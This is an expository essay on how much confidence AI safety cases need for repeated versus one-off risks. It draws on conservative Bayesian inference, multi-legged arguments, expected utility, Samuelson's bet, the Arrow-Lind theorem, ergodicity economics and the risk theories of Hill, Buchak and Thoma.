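Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that safety analyses often contain material that could support a fallback claim. This material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but Strigini thinks regulators are right to like seeing it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, show that evidence for even a modest fallback can improve the bound during early operation. Fallback claims can also be wrong. If a developer has 5% doubt about the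 main claim, and would have 5% doubt about the fallback if the main claim were false, the chance that neither limit holds is 0.25%.

### What safe operation adds

Experience can also tighten the bound. The usual way to learn from it is Bayes' rule, which requires a prior, a full description of how likely the expert considered every possible failure rate beforehand. Few experts can give one, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they are willing to state. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the method, which updates every prior that fits those beliefs on the evidence and takes the worst result.

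Before any testing, the worst prior that fits the expert's claim includes a probability x that the system always fails. One success rules that out. The worst remaining case is a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but could still have passed every test so far, and each further success makes this worst case less dangerous. Bishop and colleagues calculated the resulting bounds for an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.0005.

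| Uses without a failure | Bound at 90% initial confidence | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

After 1,000 uses, it hardly matters whether the expert started with 90% or 99% confidence. For a developer that starts with 95% confidence, the part of the bound above the claimed limit is roughly 0.019 divided by the number of clean trials. To bring the bound down to twice the limit, the developer needs about 190 clean office tasks, but about 190,000 years without a catastrophe. Initial confidence therefore matters little when clean trials accumulate quickly, but when they accumulate slowly, the developer has to rely on it for as long as it runs the model.

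However long the clean record, the bound never falls below the original limit of 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely any lower failure rate is. But if the expert also thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no faults at all, 1,000 clean uses lower the bound in the 95% column to about one in 5,300. With a 90% chance, it falls to one in 37,000. An expert might reasonably believe this of a short program that engineers have formally checked. The belief is not credible for a model doing office tasks, because the model makes errors every day. A developer might still argue that a model lacks the ability to contribute to a particular catastrophe.

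In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby uses similar mathematics to explain how aircraft software gets approved. If engineers are more than 90% confident that the software has no faults, a record without failures can support a prediction about ten times as long as the record. A new type of aircraft enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests can support a prediction for the first six months. The record from those months then supports a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger, and the airlines can ground the planes if something goes wrong. An AI developer could release a model gradually in the same way, but this protects against a catastrophe only if warning signs, such as near misses, come first.

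### A second line of argument

A developer can also look for another argument that supports the same claim. If either argument would be enough on its own and their flaws are independent, the doubts multiply, so two arguments with 5% doubt each leave only 0.25%. When a safety case depends on every step holding, the doubts add up, so ten steps with 1% doubt each can reach a total of 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine the confidence in all supporting claims as though every one were a necessary step. They no longer recommend this in general, partly because it gives no credit for diverse arguments. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that diverse arguments might raise confidence in AI safety cases.

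Engineers call such a case a multi-legged argument. Like backup pumps, its legs can fail together from a shared cause. Suppose each of two arguments has 5% doubt, but 2 percentage points of that come from an assumption they both make. The combined doubt is then about 2.1%, rather than the 0.25% it would be if the arguments were independent. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below 2%.

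Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled a safety claim supported by two arguments, or "legs". In the first, engineers test a program and find no failures, and in the second, they prove that the program meets its specification, the document that sets out what it should do. In a fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. If doubts multiplied, a second leg with 33% doubt would have the same effect. The legs are not independent, because a mistake in the specification undermines the proof and probably also the standard used to judge the test results. Littlewood and Wright therefore warn against assuming that two legs with 90% confidence each give 99% confidence together.

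Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when all its results are favourable. Suppose a program can more easily meet a specification that leaves out the difficult cases. A successful proof is then some evidence that the specification left them out, and if it did, the tests were probably too easy as well. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

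For the office model, two separate sets of safety tests would probably both rely on the assumption that the model behaves with customers as it does in tests. The developer could avoid that assumption with a second argument, that customers cannot get the dangerous information from the model because it was removed from the training data. But this argument would add little if the only evidence that the removal worked was that the model failed to produce the information in the same tests.

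## What expected utility says about repeated and one-off risks

However well a developer combines tests, arguments and operating experience, it will have some doubt left, and it must decide whether that doubt is small enough. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, it can decide without a required confidence level. The developer assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how good or bad the outcome is, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Comparing options by their expected refund bill is the simple case in which every dollar lost is equally bad. The theory also allows a loss of $50 million to be more than a million times as bad as a loss of $50, for instance because it would bankrupt the company.

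This procedure does not require the choice to be repeated. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, stress that the theory covers a decision that one person makes only once. The average is used to rank options, and nobody has to receive it as an outcome.

### How costs produce a confidence level

A confidence level still comes out of the calculation. Suppose the developer must set money aside for refunds before it knows how many it will owe. Each dollar it is short costs U, and each dollar too many costs O. Let F be the probability that the reserve is large enough. One more dollar in the reserve saves U with probability 1 − F and wastes O with probability F. The developer should keep adding dollars until the two balance:

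U × (1 − F) = O × F, so F = U / (U + O)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If a missing dollar costs 99 times as much as a spare one, the best reserve has a 99% chance of being large enough. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1 that chance is 95%, and at 999 to 1 it is 99.9%.

The developer of the office model, which handles a million tasks, is 95% confident in its safety argument. Suppose each unused dollar in the developer's reserve costs one cent in lost interest. If borrowing a missing dollar in a hurry costs nine cents, the best confidence level is 90%, and the developer needs a reserve of less than $1,000. If it costs 99 cents, the best level is 99%, and the developer needs about $500,000.

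The formula contains the two costs but not the number of tasks, so pooling many losses shrinks the margin per loss without changing the confidence level. If the costs are 99 to 1, a reserve should be large enough 99% of the time, whether it covers one loss or 10,000. On this view, a catastrophe calls for more confidence than refunds do because too small a margin is so much worse than too large a one, not because a catastrophe happens only once.

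Developers often face a yes-or-no decision instead. Suppose releasing a model brings $100 million a year in benefits, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If the safety claim is true, the risk is negligible. If it is false, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Release is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is false, multiplied by $1 billion, is less than $100 million, so the developer must be more than 90% confident in the claim. If the chance of catastrophe under a false claim could be one in ten, the developer must be more than 99.9% confident. The required confidence therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the claim is false, as well as on the damage.

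The newsvendor formula also assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose instead that every shortfall causes the same loss of 100, and that each unit of margin costs 1. If the chance of needing a margin larger than m is e⁻ᵐ, the best margin is about 4.6 units, which gives 99% confidence. If the chance is 1/m, which falls much more slowly, the best margin is 10 units, but it gives only 90% confidence. Reaching 99% would take 100 units of margin, which would cost as much as the loss itself. So when a risk has a long tail, the best margin can be larger even though it gives less confidence.

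Choosing a confidence level without considering the size of the possible losses can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose one house in 100 burns down each year, and a homeowner wants the smallest possible loss at 95% confidence. The homeowner should then refuse all fire insurance, however much a fire would destroy, because going uninsured gives a 99% chance of losing nothing, while buying insurance means certainly paying the premium.

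### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that it is a fallacy to think, as many people do, that repetition in itself makes a risk acceptable. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying that the $100 loss would hurt more than the $200 gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. The colleague argued that the law of averages would then make an overall gain almost certain.

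The colleague was right about the probability. Anyone who wins at least 34 of the 100 tosses comes out ahead, and the chance of winning fewer is about one in 2,300. But the worst possible loss has grown from $100 to $10,000, and expected utility depends on how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is.

Samuelson then proved that if a person would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth that a series of such bets could lead to, that person should refuse the whole series. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever has happened in the first 99, the person would rather not make the hundredth, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

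The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the 100 bets could lead to. If the colleague started with $50,000, that range would be $40,000 to $70,000. But most people become more willing to risk $100 as they get richer. Samuelson admitted in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes and the penalty for losing did not become infinite at lower ones.

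In 1999, Stephen Ross worked out more general conditions under which a person who refuses one favourable bet will accept a large enough number of them together. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) summarises these conditions as a limit to how bad losing can be and no limit to how good winning can be.

Whelan finds the opposite for utility functions that economists commonly use, in which people worry less about a given dollar loss as they get richer. With one of these functions, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept 11. Losing everything is infinitely bad under this function, and 11 bets can lose $1,100, so the person needs slightly more than that. Ross's and Whelan's results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the worst outcome. Repetition can make acceptable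 a bet that a person would refuse to take once if the worst outcome is tolerable, as it may be with refunds, but this gives no reason to accept repeated chances of a catastrophe.

Whelan's figures also suggest that the colleague's real mistake may have been refusing the single bet. If a person with $401 should take it, a professor with a salary and savings almost certainly should. A developer that thinks its safety margin is too thin for one office task but adequate for a million may be making the same mistake. A $50 refund is small for most companies, so the margin is probably adequate for one task too.

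### Adding risks and dividing them

Samuelson thought the colleague had confused taking on more risks with dividing one risk into smaller pieces, and should have asked for 100 bets that each paid $2 or lost $1.

| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Worst loss | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | about 1 in 2,300 |
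| 100 bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 | about 1 in 2,300 |

Adding 99 independent bets of the same size to the first makes the total ten times as uncertain, although the uncertainty per bet falls. Splitting the first bet into 100 equal, independent bets keeps the expected gain the same and cuts the uncertainty to a tenth. Anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if they can split it finely enough this way, because every dollar matters about equally when the amounts are very small.

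In Samuelson's insurance example, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the largest loss per owner stays the same and each owner's result becomes more predictable. Lippman and Mamer calculated how large a syndicate must be before a cautious investor will join it in a series of investments, none of which the investor would make alone.

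An AI developer that takes on more office tasks adds risks, so it needs a larger total reserve, even though the reserve per task falls. It can afford this because it also collects more fees and its shareholders share the remaining risk.

### Spreading a risk over a whole society

A government can divide a risk among more people than any insurer can. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that the total cost of bearing a public project's risk approaches zero as the government spreads that risk over more taxpayers. With enough taxpayers, the government can judge the project by its expected benefit alone. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their explanation that the result comes from dividing each project's risk among many people, rather than from holding many projects. The theorem therefore applies even to a project that happens only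 once.

Suppose a project will gain or lose $1 million with equal probability. Each taxpayer has $50,000 and logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% rise in wealth is equally valuable whatever a person's starting wealth. If 1,000 taxpayers share the project, each stands to gain or lose $1,000 and would pay about $10 to avoid the risk, or $10,000 in total. If a million taxpayers share it, each stands to gain or lose $1 and would pay about a thousandth of a cent, or $10 in total. Dividing a risk among n people cuts the cost to each by a factor of about n², so the total cost falls by a factor of about n.

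In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees examined the theorem's assumptions and concluded that it applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. A catastrophe that strikes a whole society violates several of those assumptions.

- **Each person's share must shrink as the population grows.** Foldes and Rees point out that this fails for public goods, which people enjoy in full rather than dividing among themselves. The same is true of a public harm. If a catastrophe gives everyone a one in 1,000 chance of dying, a larger population does not lower anyone's chance, and it raises the expected number of deaths.
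- **The government must collect all the gains and compensate all the losses.** It can repay a farmer for a flooded field, but it can't compensate people who have died.
- **The project's result must be independent of people's other income.** A catastrophe would destroy much of the income that the government would need to tax. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, notes that Arrow and Lind stated this condition themselves, but that many people have since read the theorem as covering all public investments.

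The theorem can fail for much smaller disasters too. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009) compare two disasters in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*. The 2002 floods in Germany did about €9.2 billion of direct damage, and the government raised more than enough to pay for it, mainly through taxes. Hurricane Mitch did about $2 billion of direct damage in Honduras. That was roughly $320 per person in a country where more than half the population lived in poverty, so the government could not have raised the money through taxes.

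Hochrainer and Pflug also show that the total cost of risk need not vanish as more people share it if losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps, however small the amounts. They think disasters can make losses hurt more in this way because the damage to infrastructure is random. A government with less money would choose to build a smaller road network that still worked well, whereas an earthquake may destroy the one bridge that the rest of the network depends on. If losses count double, the taxpayers in the $1 million example would pay $250,000 in total to avoid the risk, whether there were a thousand of them or a million.

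The Arrow–Lind conditions roughly hold for refunds. Even a day of failed office tasks that cost $50 million would have no noticeable effect on a country, so a public authority has little reason to demand more caution than the expected loss implies. It does have reason to demand more caution than that for the catastrophe.

### Ruin and long-run growth

A gambler who goes broke can't make the next bet, and some theorists think that averaging over possible outcomes hides this. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on heads at even odds. Each bet raises expected wealth by 20%. After ten bets, expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke. The average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount.

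In 1956, John Kelly published a rule for choosing how much to stake on a bet. As *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* restates it, a gambler who wins an even-odds bet with probability p should stake the fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth, which is 20% when p = 0.6. This stake maximises the long-run growth rate of the gambler's wealth, at about 2% per bet. A gambler who stakes 40% each time will slowly lose money in the long run, although every bet is favourable.

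Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, turned this idea into a criticism of expected utility theory. In his example, a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a person who keeps playing loses about 5% per toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, a player who started with $100 has an expected wealth of $13,150, but the median outcome is 52 cents.

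Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes, which is not true of wealth in this game. He argues that an average over possible outcomes describes what happens to a group that shares its winnings, but not to an individual, who can't share winnings across possible outcomes. He concludes that people should instead maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. If he is right, expected values suit pools of refunds but mislead anyone who faces a large risk alone, which would justify treating the two kinds of risk differently.

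Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory never assumed that anyone receives the average, or that averages over time and over outcomes are equal. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse Peters's coin toss without any theory about time. Toda (2023) shows in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* that, in a standard investment problem, maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility theory for an investor with logarithmic utility, but not for anyone more or less cautious. If shares return five percentage points more than a safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, then under the growth rule every investor should borrow to put 125% of their wealth into shares. Under expected utility theory, an investor five times as risk-averse as one with logarithmic utility should put in only 25%.

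Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which the growth rule seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 goes through three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving them with practically nothing. Process B multiplies it by ten every round, except for a one in 10,000 chance in each round of practically wiping it out. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves the person with $10 million. The growth rule still ranks A above B, because the near-total loss in B is extreme enough to outweigh everything else in the average growth rate.

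The growth rule treats losing everything as infinitely bad. If a developer counted human extinction as losing everything, the rule would forbid releasing a model with even a one in a trillion chance of causing it. The rule would also forbid holding the model back if that carried any chance of extinction, so it could not help the developer choose between the two.

Peters cites an experiment as evidence for his approach. Neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave people about $150 and had them make 312 choices between gambles for fixed dollar amounts, and another 312 between gambles for fractions of their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that the participants' preferences shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility, as the growth rule predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated every choice as if it paid out separately,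 when only ten randomly chosen rounds of each set counted. The experiment also describes how people choose, which doesn't establish how they should choose.

Expected utility theory can account for ruin by giving it a very low utility, which includes all the future gains that ruin would prevent. With money, this usually leads to sensible caution, since a second million dollars is worth less to most people than the first. The theory is harder to accept when lives are at stake. Someone who thinks that saving two million lives is exactly twice as good as saving one million has linear utility in lives, so they should accept the same kind of gamble as the gambler who stakes everything, even ten times in a row. People who find that unacceptable may want to replace expected utility with a theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

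### Whose losses count

The cost-ratio rule gives different answers depending on whose costs are counted. Suppose each unit of shortfall in a safety margin does 1,000 units of harm, and each unit of excess margin costs the firm 1 unit. The best confidence level for society is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. But if the firm goes bankrupt after losing 10 units, and limited liability protects its owners from the rest, the firm's best level is 10/11, or 90.9%.

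The firm would accept about 9% doubt that its margin is large enough, which is 91 times the level that is best for society. It could reach this figure without misjudging the probabilities or being unusually reckless. If the margin needed is normally distributed, the firm would choose a margin 1.3 standard deviations above the average need, rather than the 3.1 that is best for society.

For refunds, a founder whose savings are all in one start-up might demand more confidence than society needs, because a bad week of refunds could ruin them. An investor who owns shares in 100 start-ups would lose only 1% of the portfolio if one went bankrupt, and would probably want the founder to take more risk. Diversification would not protect the investor from a catastrophe, which would hit the investor and all 100 companies at once.

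A firm that can lose only 10 units can't pay for 1,000 units of harm, so making it liable for the full amount would not change its choice. To correct that choice, a government would have to set the confidence level itself or make the firm buy insurance for the remaining 990 units, if any insurer would sell it.

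## Theories in which higher stakes demand more confidence

Under the cost-ratio rule, the best confidence level stays the same if both costs become 1,000 times larger. Many people feel it should rise. Some theories support this view by requiring firmer beliefs when more is at stake. Others support it by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

### Hill's nested ranges

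In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the chance of fumes reaching the fields is at most one in 100,000, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land instead. Its pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, since both depend on the wind, but the benefits and the possible damage are both 1,000 times larger. If weighing the benefits against the risk justified the factory, it also justifies the new crop. The governor hesitates anyway, because the probability estimate seems solid enough for the first decision but not for the second.

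Hill thinks the governor is being reasonable, and proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief should need before it may play a role in the decision. The decision-maker's beliefs about a failure rate take the form of nested ranges. Narrower ranges are more informative, but the decision-maker holds them with less confidence. Hill's cautiousness coefficient matches each level of stakes to one of the ranges. In the version Hill works out in detail, the decision-maker judges each option by the worst rate in its range.

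Hill's confidence levels have only an order, unlike the probabilities in earlier sections. An analyst therefore doesn't have to decide that "medium" means 95%, but also can't average over the levels to get an expected loss. When there are good data, however, ordinary statistical intervals can serve as the ranges. In one of Hill's examples, the 95% interval for the failure probability of a reactor part is 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval is 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer might use a 95% interval when choosing technology for a smelting plant and a 99.9% interval for a nuclear plant, even with the same data.

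Suppose the developer of the office model can sell it for two jobs. For each office task, the developer earns 10 cents and an error costs $50. For each large bank payment, the developer earns $100 and an error costs $50,000. The error rate is the same in both jobs, but the developer is unsure what it is.

| Confidence in the range | Range for the error rate | Worst average profit per office task | Worst average profit per payment |
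|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 exactly | 9.5 cents | $95 |
| Medium | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 7.5 cents | $75 |
| High | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200 | −15 cents | −$150 |

A developer that relies on its best estimate and counts every dollar equally will take both jobs. One that always uses the widest range will refuse both. A developer that follows Hill's rule can require medium confidence for office tasks and high confidence for payments, and so accept the office job and refuse the payments job.

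The answer depends on how the developer measures the stakes. Hill uses an option's worst possible outcome. For one office task that is a $50 refund, but for a day's million tasks it is $50 million, even if errors are independent and total refunds will almost certainly be near $5,000. Taken literally, this means a well-pooled risk counts as a large one. Hill mentions alternatives, such as the probability of a result below some threshold, which would keep the stakes low for independent refunds and raise them if a shared cause could make most of the tasks fail.

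Critics of these theories often appeal to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The classic argument is that people can avoid them only if their betting odds follow the laws of probability. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that this argument assumes people have a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white. A cautious person might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. Refusing to trade between those prices cannot produce a sure loss. The same person might pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the ball is black. Hill shows that becoming more cautious as the stakes rise doesn't expose anyone to a Dutch book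 either.

Hill's approach has more trouble with a series of decisions. It has to give up either the standard principle that a rational person can rank any two options or the equally standard one that whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. Critics argue that giving up either one leads to bad sequences of choices. Hill cites attempts to answer them, but mainly argues that expected utility theory has a worse problem, because it ignores how good the evidence is. It requires a doctor to treat two patients alike if each has a two-thirds chance of a disease, even if all the tests agree for one patient and conflict for the other. Readers who see nothing wrong with that requirement have little reason to give up either principle.

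Hill's theory supports requiring more confidence for the catastrophe than for refunds, but it doesn't determine how much more, because the cautiousness coefficient is a value judgement. In a billion-dollar bet on an urn of unknown contents, one person might allow for any probability of drawing black from 0 to 100%, while another with identical beliefs might consider only 25% to 75%. Hill suggests that experts supply the ranges and policymakers decide how cautious to be. For AI, assessors would then report several ranges for a risk instead of one, and a regulator would choose among them.

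### Climate reports and hurricane insurance

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, already reports something similar, often stating both how likely an outcome is and how much confidence its authors have in that finding. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) looked at how a formal decision theory could use both.

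In its 2013 report, for example, the IPCC had high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. It had only medium confidence that warming above 6°C was "very unlikely". In IPCC vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. A planner who needs medium confidence can therefore put the chance of more than 6°C at 10% or less. A planner who needs high confidence can't use that finding, and knows only that the chance of warming outside the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C is at most 34%. For this planner, the chance of more than 6°C could be as high as 34%, more than three times the first planner's limit. This reasoning works only if the IPCC means by "confidence" what Hill means, and many researchers find the relationship between the panel's two scales unclear.

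*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies Hill's approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers buy forecasts from modelling firms, one of which combines 13 models that disagree about the underlying science. The usual practice is to take a weighted average. Some insurers distrust the average and multiply it by a safety factor, but they have no principled way to choose the factor.

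In a simplified example, an insurer sells a single $100,000 policy against a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale in 2021. Ten models give probabilities from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The insurer starts from the best-scoring model, at 0.70%, and widens the range by adding the others in order of score. It judges the stakes moderately high, so it requires medium confidence, which gives a range of 0.68% to 0.76%. It sets its price using the top of that range.

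| Method | Probability used | Price of a single policy | Price per policy if it sells 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Hill's approach, medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

Most of the price of a single policy is the $5,000 cost of holding capital in case the hurricane comes. In the example, selling 20 policies spreads that cost to $250 per policy. But the extra $40 for doubt about the science stays the same, because all 20 prices rely on the same models.

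Roussos and colleagues argue that an insurer should not simply use the average of the models, even when it has a better forecasting record than any single model, because the records are too short to trust. There are at most 120 years of usable hurricane data, while British regulators want insurers to go bust no more than once in 200 years. Forecasters can also choose from dozens of scoring rules, which may rank the models differently. An insurer could still put the average at the centre of its ranges and widen them as the stakes rise.

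The approach still relies heavily on judgement. Roussos and colleagues moved the boundary between medium and high confidence because one of the ten models came from work on a different region. Bradley (2025) points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most rival theories take the size of the range as given, although choosing it is a large part of the decision. If all ten models share a mistake, the true probability may lie outside even the widest range.

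### Buchak's extra weight for bad outcomes

Hill's theory is about probabilities that people don't know well. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), that people may also be cautious about probabilities they know exactly. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble with two outcomes has the value

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

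Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better counts for only 25%. With this function, the value of a gamble is the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second accident offers 1.5 expected lives saved, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.75, so the centre should save the one person. This choice can't maximise ordinary expected utility if every life counts equally.

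The case for the safe choice weakens when someone evaluates many such gambles together. If the centre adopts one policy for 100 independent pairs of accidents, the safe policy saves 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average and has about a one in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100.

| Decisions evaluated together | Lives saved by the safe policy | Expected lives saved by the risky policy | Risk-weighted value of the risky policy |
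|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, independent | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100, independent | 100 | 150 | 141.5 |
| 100, all succeeding or failing together | 100 | 150 | 75 |

Three independent decisions are enough to make the risky policy better. But if a single cause decides all 100 outcomes, pooling does not help, and the centre should choose the safe policy. Buchak's theory can therefore justify more caution about a risk that cannot be pooled than about a poolable one with the same expected loss.

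The extra caution may be modest. With r(p) = p², a very small chance of catastrophe gets a weight of about twice its probability. In the earlier example of a release worth $100 million a year, this raises the required confidence from 90% to 95%. A steeper function would raise it further, but the theory leaves the choice of function to the decision-maker.

A critic can object that the recommendation depends on how the choices are grouped. A centre that considers the accidents one at a time will take the safe option 100 times and save 100 people, although by its own standards it would have done better to take the risky option every time. The natural reply is that anyone who knows more such choices are coming should settle on a policy for all of them. That works for a rescue centre with a long future, but not when a different person faces each choice.

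### The user's choice and the designer's policy

AI systems raise this difficulty because it is often unclear on whose behalf they make choices, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car could stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have made this one decision, or for the designer or regulator, who decides thousands of similar cases at once.

In Thoma's example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian while another car, with two people in it, comes up in the next lane. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people. Changing lanes therefore causes fewer expected deaths, 0.002 rather than 0.003. Thoma expects that many drivers would still stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and doesn't think this is irrational or immoral.

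A designer who must settle 100,000 such cases sees the choice differently. Always staying in the lane kills 300 people on average. Always changing lanes kills 200 on average, with less than a 1% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma argues that this designer should minimise expected deaths. In standard AI design, engineers already do something similar when they build a system to maximise its expected score, and Thoma thinks they have largely taken the designer's view without noticing.

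The case for the user's view is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company has no special right to impose its own attitude on them. Users also have to live with the memory of an accident. Cars could therefore come with adjustable risk settings, though more people would almost certainly die overall. The designer's view avoids those deaths, but owners would find their cars making choices they consider wrong, and companies or governments would control decisions that individuals used to make.

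Thoma argues that a cautious driver and a designer who minimises expected deaths can both be consistent, because users and designers face different decisions. No driver ever has to choose for 100,000 cases, as a designer does. Thoma makes this argument in reply to the objection that the right thing to do in an emergency can't depend on who is thinking about it.

Thoma assumes that the probabilities are known and the cases independent. If instead every car used the same faulty software for judging speed, and the true chance of a crash were 1% rather than 0.1%, changing lanes would kill about 2,000 people. The designer's perspective would no longer justify ignoring risk, but the designer would still be better placed to notice the problem, since no single driver could see it.

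Most customers of the office model would be content to leave refunds to the developer, which pays for them. The risk of catastrophe is a stronger reason to consider all the tasks together. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe and handles 365 million tasks a year, the average chance per task is about one in 365 billion. Any customer could reasonably ignore that, so only someone who looks at the yearly total will treat the risk as serious.

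### One accident with 1,000 deaths or 1,000 accidents with one

Adding up expected deaths treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators instead set stricter limits for accidents with many deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the risk with the less spread-out death toll when two risks have the same expected number of deaths.

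Examples point in both directions on whether deaths that happen together are worse than the same number spread out. The American president and vice president don't travel together, so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective, should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of dying is the same either way, and flying together nearly removes the chance that some of them will be left to grieve. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a certainty of 200 deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. He would give priority to the second, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

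Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another attractive idea, that people should share risks fairly. For example, a government might have to choose between letting one person face a 20% chance of death and exposing two people to independent 10% chances.

| Option | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person faces 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
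| Two people face 10% each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

If the two people share the risk, both could die. If the government cares only about the number of deaths and prefers to share the risk, it must consider the second death less bad than the first. Catastrophe aversion requires it to consider the second death worse, so the government can't have both preferences. Keeney proved this for risks to the public in general.

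The conflict depends on judging outcomes by the number of deaths alone. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) later separated the fairness of the risks beforehand from the fairness of the deaths afterwards, and counted both alongside the number of deaths. A government can then value fairness and also dislike catastrophes, though it must sometimes trade one against the other. Fairness gives little help with a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally. If both people in the example faced the same 10% chance of dying and would live or die together, the risk would be perfectly fair beforehand, but the number of deaths would vary as much as possible.

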